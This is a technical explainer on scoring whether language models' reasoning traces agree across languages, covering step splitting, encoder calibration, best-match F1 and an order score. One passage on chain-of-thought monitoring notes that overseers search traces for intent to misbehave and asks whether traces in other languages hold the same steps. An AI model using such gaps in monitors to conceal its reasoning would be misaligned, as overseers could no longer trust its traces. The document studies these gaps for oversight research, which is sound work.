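# Comparing a model's reasoning steps across languages with similarity scores

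## What it means for a model to reason consistently across languages

Large language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and they can do so in many languages. Researchers want to know whether that reasoning stays the same when only the language of the question changes. A common method is to turn each piece of reasoning into numbers, score how similar the numbers are, and treat a high average score as a sign that the model reasons consistently.

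*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model was asked "Is it safe to wear sandals in snow?" in English and in Spanish, and answered no both times. The English reasoning has five steps: what sandals are like, what snow is like, the risks of frostbite and slipping, whether thick socks would help (not much), and the conclusion. The Spanish reasoning has four steps, none of them about socks. It starts with the dangers of exposing the feet to cold and wet, lists the main risks, compares sandals with winter boots, which the English reasoning doesn't discuss, and ends by advising closed, waterproof shoes with a good grip.

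Sun and colleagues gave this pair a whole-trace similarity (H) of 0.875 but a structural similarity (S) of only 0.338. H compares the two texts as wholes and has a maximum of 1, so 0.875 means roughly that both texts are about the same thing. Both mention sandals, snow and cold feet, and both answer no. S compares the reasoning step by step. A score of 0 is the level of unrelated sentences and 1 is the level of a sentence and its own translation, so the steps in this pair are about a third of the way up the scale.

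A score of 0.875 does not mean "87.5% the same". In a check on an English and a Chinese text, Sun and colleagues swapped in reasoning about corporate governance that shared only the final "no". H was still 0.346, while S fell to 0.035. The two scores use different scales, so the gap between them means little by itself. The sandals pair is an illustration, not a typical case. On StrategyQA, the set of yes/no questions it comes from, the average S ranged from 0.515 to 0.598 across six models.

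### Traces, steps and vectors

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, often called a chain of thought. A step is one unit of that text, and researchers choose a convention for where each step begins and ends. Sun and colleagues told every model to start each step with an English header such as "Step 1:", whatever the language of the rest, so that a simple program could split all the traces by the same rule. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats each sentence as a step. A trace with five steps under the first convention might have fifteen under the second.

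Models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should yield the same trace every time. At higher temperatures, even repeating the same question in English yields different traces. Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which removes this random variation from the comparison but gives them only one trace per question and language.

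The scoring needs a second, usually much smaller model, a sentence encoder. It turns a piece of text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more, also known as an embedding. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A multilingual encoder should do this across languages too, so that "it is cold" and "hace frío" end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

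$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

H is this cosine computed between two vectors, one for each entire trace. S uses cosines between single sentences, rescaled for the language pair, to find the best match for each step. A companion score, τ, measures how well the order of the matched steps agrees, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (the same). For the sandals pair, τ was 0.009, so the steps had almost no common order.

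### Four claims under one word

"The model reasons consistently across languages" can mean at least four things:

- The answers agree.
- The visible reasoning agrees, so that the traces make the same points, perhaps in the same order.
- The visible reasoning is faithful, which means that each trace reflects the computation that produced its answer.
- The internal computation is the same, whatever the model happens to write down.

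People slide easily from one of these to another, and mostly they shouldn't. The sandals pair has matching answers and only partly matching reasoning. The reverse also happens. Sun and colleagues describe a question about the premiums for a 15,000-dollar life insurance policy, which Claude Opus 4.6 answered in English, Spanish and Chinese. All three traces follow the same broad plan: take a premium rate per thousand dollars for each type of policy, multiply by 15, and look for the option nearest to the difference. But the model assumed different rates in each language, and it chose option A in English, D in Spanish and I in Chinese. (The right option was B.)

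Faithfulness is a separate matter from whether two traces match. Two traces could match sentence for sentence and both be rationalisations of an answer the model reached in some other way. A model could also do the same internal work in both languages but write it up differently. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a step faithful: the model's internal activations must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. Comparing two finished texts cannot establish either condition.

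A text-similarity score bears directly on only one of the four claims, that the visible reasoning agrees. Even then, it measures only how close some vectors are, and the researcher infers from this that the texts make the same points. That inference can fail. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that cosine distance can place contradictory claims close together. Sun and colleagues state that they make no claim about the computation behind the traces.

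Researchers use the word "consistency" for different properties. One survey, *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), defines it broadly enough to cover any similar use of language in similar settings, as well as the avoidance of contradictions. Another, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), uses it for agreement across rewordings, random samples and translations. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) counts a transcript as consistent if its answer follows from its own reasoning, which can be tested with only one trace. A reader who meets the phrase "high reasoning consistency" therefore has to check what the researchers compared, because sometimes they compared no reasoning at all.

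### Counting matching answers

Lai and Nissim (2024), in *mCoT*, defined multilingual reasoning consistency as the extent to which a model arrives at the same answer to the same question in different languages. They expected the reasoning to be logically similar too, but they scored only the answers. For each pair of languages, they counted how often the model was right in both and, separately, how often its wrong answers coincided. In one of their problems, Silvia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, and the model must work out how much she has left. A model that answers 8 dollars in both languages is counted as right in both, whatever steps it took.

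A year later Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used a single figure that works for any number of languages or wordings. The model solves each question n times, once per variation. The score for the question is the share of solutions that yield the most frequent answer, and the overall score is the average over all questions:

$$RC=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i=1}^{|M|}\frac{\max_j |S_j|}{n}$$

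Here M is the set of questions, and S_j is the group of solutions to question i that end in answer j. Suppose a model solves the bagel problem in five languages and gets 8, 8, 8, 20 and 38. Three of the five solutions give the most frequent answer, 8, so the question scores 0.6. If the model gives the same answer to a second question in all five languages, that question scores 1 and the average is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 1/n, here 0.2, when no two answers agree. The score does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so answering the bagel problem with 20, which is wrong, in all five languages would also score 1.

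The definition matters even when we compare only the final answers. Sun and colleagues count a question as free of disagreement if the model is right in every language or wrong in every language. If we look only at the three languages above, the answers to the insurance question (A, D and I) would pass that test because all three are wrong. But Lai and colleagues' formula would give them 1/3, the minimum score.

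Lai and colleagues varied the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the wording of the question, and its language. Every model they tested was least consistent across languages, whereas shuffling the examples left every consistency score above 0.9. Some of this gap arises because models are worse at solving the problems in some languages. Phi3-7B, a small model, solved 89.2% of the problems in English but 5.2% in Telugu, so its Telugu answers had little chance of matching its English ones. Agreement between answers is still useful. When Lai and colleagues took the most frequent answer across 11 languages as the final one, Aya-expanse-32B's accuracy rose to 90.8%, from 86.0% in English alone.

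Researchers moved on to comparing traces partly because answer agreement becomes uninformative once models are accurate. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that recent models score 90% or more in several languages on MGSM, a set of translated grade-school math problems. A model that is right on 90% of the questions in each of two languages must give matching answers on at least 80% of them, however it reached those answers. Agreement is also uninformative when there are few possible answers, since random guesses to a yes/no question in two languages would match half the time.

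The other reason to compare reasoning steps is that a final answer shows little about how the model reached it. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) cites studies that attribute much of the performance gap between English and other languages to models misunderstanding the question, before any further reasoning begins. A wrong final number doesn't show whether the model misread the question or made an arithmetic error. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that multilingual research had concentrated on final-answer accuracy and left the reasoning traces largely unexplored. They used separate tests for answer consistency, trace consistency and faithfulness.

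### Who relies on comparable traces

A person who asks in Spanish will normally read only the Spanish trace. Qi and colleagues point out that users can oversee a model through its trace only if they can read it, and the models they tested in 2025 often fell back into English. On competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 wrote its trace in the requested language 46.3% of the time. Forcing the trace to open with a phrase in that language raised the figure to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. The fallback can also make similarity scores misleading, because if the "French" trace is really in English, a high score shows only that two English texts are alike.

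Readers do rely on reasoning traces. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates exam problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and asked which answers were correct. Participants who also saw the reasoning trace accepted 76% of the right answers, against 61% for those who saw the answer alone. The published accuracy figures imply that both groups accepted slightly more than half of the wrong answers (about 55% and 53%). Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, which seems a little stronger than those numbers support, with 25 people per group. Still, if a trace affects what people believe, a Spanish trace with different content might affect them differently. Sun and colleagues have not tested this and say that doing so would require a study with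 human readers.

Ordinary users often don't see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. A similarity score computed on summaries would partly reflect the summariser.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) deals with pupils who reach the same wrong answer by different faulty routes, so a teacher can't tell from the answer alone what to correct. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) used models in place of both tutors and pupils across 11 languages, and found that the best set-up for giving hints depended on the language and the model. A teacher who gives a model's worked solutions to a mixed-language class would want to know whether the Hindi version teaches the same method as the English one.

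Auditors check models before release, monitors check them during use, and investigators check them after an incident, a division taken from the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that overseers can search traces for an intent to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour. Language already matters in some of these checks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a trace 0 for legibility if its language differs from that of the prompt, even if the trace is in readable English and the question was in Chinese. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring to work. The trace has to exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it has to be readable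 and faithful, the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and the trace has to add something to what the model's actions already reveal. Meeting all five in English would not show whether the Hindi trace for the same request contains the same steps.

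## How a step-level similarity score is computed

To compare two traces step by step, researchers split each trace into steps, convert the steps to vectors, make the two languages comparable, match steps across the traces, and combine the matches into one score. Each stage involves a choice that can change the score. For example, the same table of step similarities can yield 0.80 under one matching rule and 0.40 under another. Sun and colleagues publish the formulas and constants behind their scores, so a reader can follow their calculation exactly from the text and see where a different choice would have changed the result.

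### Splitting the traces

Sun and colleagues' parser first looks for the English step headers the prompt requires. If it finds none, it tries the equivalent headers in the study's seven languages, then plain numbered lists, then paragraph breaks. It stops at the line that gives the final answer. A simple text rule then divides each step into sentences. The process uses no language model. On Claude Opus 4.6's StrategyQA traces, the parser found steps in every trace in six of the languages and in all but one of the 458 Arabic traces.

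But the parser can only recover the boundaries the model wrote, and a model may divide the same work differently in two languages. Sun and colleagues give an example from SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, in which the task is to find the pressure of a gas before compression. The Hindi trace finds the original volume, states Boyle's law, computes the pressure, converts it to atmospheres and rounds. The Russian trace covers the same work, but it lists the data first, then applies Boyle's law and computes the pressure in a single step. Both reach 3.38 atmospheres, and most readers would probably call them the same solution. Yet S is only 0.269, lower than for the sandals pair. Sun and colleagues attribute the low score to how the two traces divide the work. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because every Hindi step has a fairly clear Russian counterpart. The encoder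 may also handle short steps full of formulas poorly.

Headers are only available if the prompt asks for them, and long free-flowing reasoning usually has none. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, avoided parsing by comparing prefixes of equal length. They gave two small reasoning models competition mathematics problems in six languages and compared the first 32 tokens of each trace with the first 32 tokens of the English trace, then the first 64, and so on up to the first 992. This works on any text, but it assumes that equal numbers of tokens carry roughly equal amounts of reasoning.

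That assumption is doubtful across languages. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put the same questions to five models in English and Norwegian. English answers to English questions averaged 428 words and 614 tokens, while Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions averaged 345 words and 804 tokens. At those rates, 32 tokens hold about 22 English words but only 14 Norwegian ones. Part of this gap arises because some phrases are written as one word in Norwegian, and the ratio depends on the tokenizer. So when two 32-token prefixes differ, the model may just have got less far in one language. Growing prefixes also overlap heavily. The last two share about 97% of their text, so a new idea near the end of the window barely changes the score.

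A third option is to have another model write the steps. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model on several ways to solve each problem. To find solutions that used different strategies, they had a language model summarise each long solution in three to five steps. They prompted it to be specific about the method but abstract about numbers, for example to write that the solver combines the individual rates instead of "1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2". This removes a lot of noise, such as differences in style and in how much arithmetic the solver writes out, but it would also remove differences that matter for other purposes. The insurance traces described earlier followed one plan but assumed different premium rates in English, Spanish and Chinese, and summaries of this kind would probably make them look the same.

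The smallest unit in use is the single claim. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* proposes breaking a mathematical trace into atomic claims and putting numbers, units and variable names into a standard form. Two traces would then no longer differ just because one calls an unknown x and the other calls it n. This adds a processing step that can fail, since it requires deciding what counts as one claim.

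### Bridging the languages

An encoder trained only on English is of little use for a Hindi sentence, so researchers either use a multilingual encoder or translate everything into English first.

Sun and colleagues embed each sentence directly with LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder. This assumes that LaBSE places a sentence and its translation close together, and does so about equally well for every pair of languages. Bajpai and Chakraborty compared prefixes both with a multilingual encoder on the original text and with an English encoder after translating each prefix into English using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they compared 100 sampled openings per question within a language, they used only the translation method, to avoid the biases of multilingual encoders.

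Translation can make the traces look more alike than they are, because a good translator produces fluent English and may tidy up a confused passage or replace an unusual phrase with a standard one. Computing the score both ways, as Bajpai and Chakraborty did for the growing prefixes, at least shows whether a pattern depends on how the languages were made comparable.

### Why raw cosines need calibration

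The average cosine between unrelated sentences, taken from traces about different questions in two languages, depends on the language pair. With LaBSE on StrategyQA, Sun and colleagues found that it ranged from 0.157 in one pair to 0.381 in another. A raw cosine of 0.38 is therefore typical of unrelated sentences in one pair and well above the unrelated level in another. If we compared raw averages, we might conclude that a model reasons more consistently between two languages when the encoder merely puts all text in those languages closer together.

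Sun and colleagues call this average the floor and estimate it separately for each language pair, from up to 10,000 pairs of sentences. They also estimate a ceiling, which is roughly the highest cosine one can expect from sentences that mean the same thing. For this they have a language model translate up to 500 trace sentences in each direction, compute the cosine between each sentence and its translation, and take the 90th percentile. They then rescale every cosine c:

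$$\tilde c=\frac{c-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Rescaled scores below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1. On StrategyQA, the ceilings averaged 0.944. If we use that average as the ceiling for both language pairs, a raw cosine of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.157)/(0.944 − 0.157) = 0.56 in the pair with the lowest floor and (0.60 − 0.381)/(0.944 − 0.381) = 0.39 in the pair with the highest.

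Because the ceiling is a 90th percentile, about nine in ten sentences score below 1 against their own translation, so a trace whose steps are exact translations of another's will not normally reach an S of 1. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile over the maximum so that a few unusually literal translations would not set the top of the scale. They also cap the ceiling at 0.98 and keep it at least 0.10 above the floor. On SciBench, all 21 language pairs hit the cap, presumably because sentences that are mostly equations barely change in translation.

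The translator might matter, since Claude Opus 4.6 both translated the sentences and wrote some of the traces. To check this, Sun and colleagues re-estimated the StrategyQA ceilings with a model from Mistral, a different developer. No ceiling moved by more than 0.013, and the average S rose by 0.002. The choice of encoder affects how much correction is needed far more. The floors range from 0.157 to 0.381 under LaBSE, but from 0.008 to 0.022 under BGE-M3, another multilingual encoder, and from 0.046 to 0.055 under MiniLM, a smaller one. So the problem is real for LaBSE but may be minor for a study that uses another encoder.

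Calibration fixes only the two ends of the scale, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same degree of shared meaning in English–Spanish as in Hindi–Chinese. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on rankings within one language pair.

A comparison within one language needs a different ceiling, because translating an English sentence into English returns the same sentence. The ceiling would always equal the cap, which would lower the scores. For English–English comparisons, Sun and colleagues instead use the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase.

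### Matching steps by their best counterpart

The most common matching rule lets every item choose its best counterpart in the other text. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, took the rule over from earlier work on text similarity and used it to compare machine translations and image captions with human-written ones. For every token in the machine's sentence they find the most similar token in the human sentence and average these best similarities, which gives precision. Doing the same from the human sentence gives recall. They then combine the two into an F1 score, the harmonic mean:

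$$F_1(p,r)=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Suppose a two-step trace matches two steps of a ten-step trace perfectly, and the other eight steps match nothing. Coverage is 1.0 for the short trace and 0.2 for the long one. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60.

BERTScore also used an earlier version of the floor. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average score of random sentence pairs, then rescale the result so that the maximum stays at 1. They did this within single languages to make the scores easier to read, and did not use an equivalent of the translation ceiling.

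*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies best-match scoring to whole reasoning steps. For each step in a model's reasoning, it finds the most similar step in a reference solution and converts their cosine to (1 + cosine)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. The mean over all steps measures how well the reasoning matches the reference. The minimum is also useful, because the worst-matched reference step points to something the model left out, and the worst-matched model step points to something superfluous. The conversion makes the scores look high. Two sentences with a cosine of 0.2, which unrelated text can have, score 0.6. *ROSCOE* is meant to measure the quality of reasoning against a reference, whereas Sun and colleagues compare two traces without treating either as the standard, so they need to check how well each trace covers the other.

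Sun and colleagues use the F1 rule twice. They first apply it to the sentences inside each pair of steps. Suppose an English step has two sentences, whose calibrated similarities to the single sentence of a Spanish step are 0.9 and 0.3. The English side averages 0.6, the Spanish side has a best match of 0.9, and F1 is 0.72. That becomes the similarity of the two steps. Doing this for every combination gives a matrix A, with one row for each of the t_a steps in one trace and one column for each of the t_b steps in the other. They then apply the same rule to the matrix:

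$$S=F_1\!\left(\frac{1}{t_a}\sum_i \max_j A_{ij},\;\frac{1}{t_b}\sum_j \max_i A_{ij}\right)$$

Several steps may share the same counterpart, so that one long step in Spanish can match two short ones in English. The usual alternative limits how much each item can be matched and looks for the best overall assignment. Zhang and colleagues tried a method of this kind on translated sentences, and it did not consistently improve agreement with human ratings. Their test matched tokens in translations, so it is only weak evidence about reasoning steps.

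Choosing the best match also biases the score upwards. The floor is the average similarity of unrelated sentences, but the score uses each sentence's highest similarity out of several, which is usually above that average. Two unrelated traces should therefore score a little over 0.

Calibration can change the ranking of trace pairs within one language pair, although Sun and colleagues argue that it cannot because it moves every cosine by the same rule. Their argument holds for single cosines, apart from ties at 0 and 1, but not strictly for S. Suppose the floor is 0.3, the ceiling is 0.9 and every step is one sentence. The first trace pair has calibrated coverage of 0.8 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, so its S is 0.533. The second has 0.54 in both directions, so its S is 0.54 and it ranks higher. Without calibration, the first pair's coverages are 0.78 and 0.54, and the second's are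 both 0.624. Their scores become 0.638 and 0.624, so the first pair ranks higher. This seems to matter little in practice. Sun and colleagues report that their main ranking result moved by less than 0.0001 in the three evaluations where they removed the calibration.

### A worked example

Suppose trace A has three steps, trace B has two, and the calibrated similarities between them are as follows.

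| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.7 |

We would expect this pattern if A described the cold and the wet in separate steps, B covered both in one step, and both traces then drew the same conclusion.

For S, we take the highest value in each row (0.9, 0.8 and 0.7), which average 0.80. The highest values in the columns are 0.9 and 0.7, which also average 0.80, so F1 is 0.80.

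Now suppose we compare the same traces by position instead, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. The similarities are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.60. A3 has no counterpart, and if we count it as zero, the average over three steps is 0.40. Comparing by position works only if both traces divide the reasoning into steps in the same way. If one trace merges two steps, every later comparison is misaligned.

*Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes how the steps within each trace relate to one another, then compares the two patterns entry by entry. The comparison therefore relies on position, though less obviously, and requires both traces to have the same number of steps.

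### Scoring the order

S does not depend on the order of the steps. If we reversed trace B, every row and column would keep the same best value, so S would still be 0.80. To measure order, Sun and colleagues adapt Kendall's τ, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. The ordinary version counts the pairs of items that come in the same order in both rankings, subtracts the number that come in the opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs.

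The ordinary version needs to know which item corresponds to which, and here that is uncertain. So Sun and colleagues turn each row of the matrix into a set of probabilities. They cube the similarities, which makes the larger ones stand out, and divide by the row total:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}^{3}}{\sum_{j'}A_{ij'}^{3}}$$

In the example, A1 corresponds to B1 with probability 0.989, A2 corresponds to B1 with probability 0.950, and A3 corresponds to B2 with probability 0.997. (If a row contains only zeros, every step of the other trace gets the same probability.)

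For each pair of steps in A, we can now work out the probability that their counterparts come in the same order in B, in the opposite order, or are the same step, which is a tie. Averaging over all pairs of steps gives three numbers that add up to 1: M_con for the same order, M_dis for the opposite order and M_tie for ties. The score in this direction is

$$\tau^{A\to B}=M_{con}-M_{dis}$$

Sun and colleagues divide this by the sum of all three, but that sum is always 1. They then do the same from B to A and average the two results.

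The pairs A1–A3 and A2–A3 are almost certainly in the same order in B. But A1 and A2 both correspond to B1, so that pair is a tie with probability 0.940. The average probabilities over the three pairs are 0.661 for the same order, 0.003 for the opposite order and 0.336 for ties, which gives a score of 0.657. From B to A, the only pair of steps is almost certainly in the same order, so the score is 0.940. The mean of the two scores is 0.80.

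So τ is 0.80 even though no steps are out of order. Almost all of the missing 0.20 comes from the tie. When three steps are matched to two, at least two of them must share a match, so τ can never exceed 0.83. Sun and colleagues describe a variant that leaves ties out, which gives 0.99 here. They prefer the version with ties because they want the score to fall when several steps match the same step. That choice is defensible, but it means τ partly measures how finely each trace divides its reasoning, which isn't clear from the name "order consistency".

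A reader could also misread τ in the opposite direction, because each row is divided by its own total and only the relative sizes within a row matter. If every similarity in the matrix were a tenth as large, S would fall from 0.80 to 0.08, but τ would still be 0.80. In the corporate-governance check above, S was only 0.035, but τ was 0.495. Sun and colleagues advise reading τ together with S, and τ is hard to interpret when S is low.

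### Other matching rules

Ju and colleagues match in one direction only. They take the solution with fewer summarised steps, find the nearest step in the longer solution for each of its m steps, and average the cosine distances:

$$D=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\bigr)$$

B is the shorter trace. If we treat the numbers in the example as plain cosines, its steps have distances of 0.1 and 0.3, so D is 0.20. The calculation leaves out steps that appear only in the longer solution. Ju and colleagues intended this, because a more detailed write-up of the same strategy shouldn't count as a different strategy. But it is a serious limitation for comparing languages, because the distance doesn't change if the Spanish trace lacks a step that the English one has, as with the socks in the sandals pair.

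Ju and colleagues tested their measure on 100 mathematics problems. Each method picked the two most different solutions to a problem, and a language model judged whether the two used different strategies. Their measure succeeded 53% of the time, against 40% for embeddings of the full text and 27% for random choice. Embeddings of the whole summary reached 48%, so summarising accounted for eight of the 13 points gained over full-text embeddings. Matching step by step added the other five, which is a small margin on 100 problems.

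*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* replaces the cosine itself, since cosines can miss a contradiction such as the one between "thick socks prevent frostbite" and "thick socks do not prevent frostbite". The proposal uses an entailment model instead, which estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. The distance between two claims c and c′ is

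$$d(c,c')=1-\tfrac12\bigl[p(c\Rightarrow c')+p(c'\Rightarrow c)\bigr]$$

Paraphrases entail each other, so their distance is near 0. A specific claim and a vaguer one that follows from it are about 0.5 apart. Contradictory claims and unrelated claims are both near 1, because in neither case does one claim entail the other. The distance can therefore distinguish a contradiction from a paraphrase, but not from a change of subject. Golovneva and colleagues score contradiction directly, using an entailment model to find the two steps within a trace that are most likely to contradict each other.

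The proposal then aligns the two lists of claims in order, so that matches cannot cross, and selects the alignment with the lowest total distance. Each matched pair adds its distance to the total, each unmatched claim adds 1, and the total is divided by the length of the longer list. If each claim can have only one partner, the best alignment in the example pairs A1 with B1 (0.1) and A3 with B2 (0.3) and leaves A2 unmatched (1). The distance is 1.4/3 = 0.47, or 0.53 as a similarity. This score combines content and order in one number, whereas Sun and colleagues keep them separate.

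The proposal is designed for repeated samples of the same mathematics problem, and its planned confirmatory study has no results yet. Its entailment model was trained on English sentence pairs, so comparing steps across languages would require translating the steps into English or using a multilingual model instead.

The matching rules differ most clearly when we alter the example. The second column of results below swaps B's two steps. The third replaces A2 with an unrelated step that has a similarity of 0.1 to everything. We show distances as similarities (1 minus the distance) and apply every rule to the same matrix, although in practice each rule would start from different numbers.

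| Rule | Original | B1 and B2 swapped | A2 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match in both directions (S) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Best match from the shorter trace only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equal positions, extra step ignored | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal positions, extra step counted as 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Alignment in order, one partner each | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Order score (τ) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.82 |

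Only S and the two positional scores fall when A2 becomes irrelevant. The in-order alignment score doesn't change, because that alignment had already left A2 unmatched when it repeated B1. A reported similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret unless the study names the rule it used.

### The whole-trace baseline

H is the cosine between the vectors of two entire traces, so computing it doesn't require splitting the traces into steps or matching those steps. Sun and colleagues include it because comparing whole responses this way is common, and they want to know what it misses.

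The main technical problem is length, because LaBSE accepts at most 256 tokens and many of the traces run to more than 1,000. Sun and colleagues tried LaBSE, which embedded only the opening of these longer traces, and found the results uninformative. They instead computed H with BGE-M3, which accepts about 8,000 tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues kept LaBSE for their English and Norwegian answers, but checked the effect of the cut-off by splitting each answer into windows of 250 words, embedding each window and averaging the vectors. The mean similarity was about 0.83 with or without the windows. This suggests that the cut-off matters less for answers of a few hundred words, although 250 words can exceed 256 tokens, so some text was probably still missing. Averaging also discards the order of the windows, and a single unusual passage has little effect on the mean of a long text.

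H is a raw cosine with no floor or ceiling, and in Sun and colleagues' main results it comes from a different encoder than S. They therefore report the difference between H and S but do not treat it as a distance. To compare the two scores, they check whether the trace pairs that rank high on H within a language pair also rank high on S.

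## What a reference path and an average can establish

A matching rule scores one pair of traces at a time. Researchers with traces in seven languages, or a hundred sampled traces for one question, also have to decide which pairs to score and how to combine the scores. They either pick one trace as the reference path and score the others against it, or they score every pair. Either choice limits what a high average can show, even if every score is accurate. The derivations and invented examples below are our own, and we cite sources for measured figures.

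### Choosing what to compare against

| Reference | What a high average means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written chain | The model's reasoning resembles an accepted solution | Good alternatives also resemble that solution |
| English trace | The other traces are close to the English one | English is a suitable standard |
| Greedy trace | Random samples stay close to the trace at temperature 0 | The greedy trace is typical |
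| Most central sample | Many samples lie close to one of them | The largest group of samples matters most |
| Graph of required steps | The trace contains what the solution needs | Somebody can list those steps |
| None (all pairs) | The traces resemble one another on average | Every trace counts equally |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Consistency*, used human-written chains. They took 1,000 questions from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and prompted models to give one, two or three reasoning steps and then a conclusion. Their Alignment Score never compares a model's step with a reference step directly. Instead, an entailment model looks at two steps within the same chain and estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The entropy of these three probabilities measures how unsure the entailment model is:

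$$E(S_i,S_j)=-\sum_{k}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when one relation is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. Calculating it for every pair of steps gives a pattern of entropies for the model's chain, and the reference chain has its own pattern. Wang and colleagues rescale the patterns into distributions and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Alignment Score is 100 × (1 − divergence).

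Because the score compares patterns, a chain about volcanoes could match a chain about boiling water perfectly if the entailment model's uncertainty was the same for the corresponding pairs of steps. The published algorithm also computes the reference entropies once, before it goes through the model's chains, which suggests that one worked example may serve as the reference for many questions. If so, the score measures how well a model imitates the form of the example more than whether it makes the right points.

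The results fit that reading. GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model, solves about 1% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, while GPT-4 solves about 95%. On two-step chains, they scored 71.6 and 74.8. The score correlates with GSM8K accuracy across the seven models (0.80), but a three-point gap between two such different models is hard to use. On one-step chains, GPT-4 scored 50.4, below GPT-3.5-turbo's 57.3. Wang and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote short steps that followed the template, while GPT-4 was more cautious and pointed out, for example, that the context gave no data to support a claim. So GPT-4 lost points for sound reasoning that didn't look like the reference.

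An English reference has the same problem. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model answered a multiple-choice question about seed dormancy in English and in Chinese. In English it started rejecting options almost at once, while in Chinese it first defined dormancy and explained what ends it before rejecting any. It chose the right answer both times, and S was 0.384. With English as the reference, the Chinese trace would count as a departure from the standard, although its reasoning is no worse. A study that uses an English reference can show that Hindi traces are far from English ones, but not that they are worse or how close they are to Chinese ones.

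Sun and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 give no reason to choose English as the reference on the grounds that it is usually in the middle, with the other languages spread around it. They publish S for all 21 pairs of their seven languages. On SciBench, the six pairs that include English average 0.619 and the other 15 average 0.607. On StrategyQA the order reverses, at 0.591 and 0.602. On MMLU-ProX, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, the averages are almost equal (0.570 and 0.573). Spanish has a higher average similarity to the other languages than English does on all three. These differences are small, and calibration makes comparisons between language pairs only approximate.

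By contrast, the whole-trace score H is higher for pairs that include English, which average 0.821 on MMLU-ProX, while the others average 0.790. H is not calibrated, so this gap may only mean that the encoder places English text closer to text in other languages.

A greedy trace is the natural reference for studying randomness because it is what the model writes at temperature 0, but it may not be typical of the model's samples. Suppose a model can start a problem with one of three words. One leads to method A and has a probability of 40%, and the other two lead to method B and have a probability of 30% each. Greedy decoding picks method A, although 60% of samples use method B. Most samples would then score low against the greedy trace but high against one another. Since Sun and colleagues have only greedy traces, we can't tell from their data whether the English one is typical of what the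 model writes in English.

The most central sample avoids this because it is defined as the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. For the same reason, its average usually overstates how similar the samples are to each other. If we used each sample as the reference in turn, the mean of the resulting averages would equal the average over all pairs, and the highest of them can't be below that mean.

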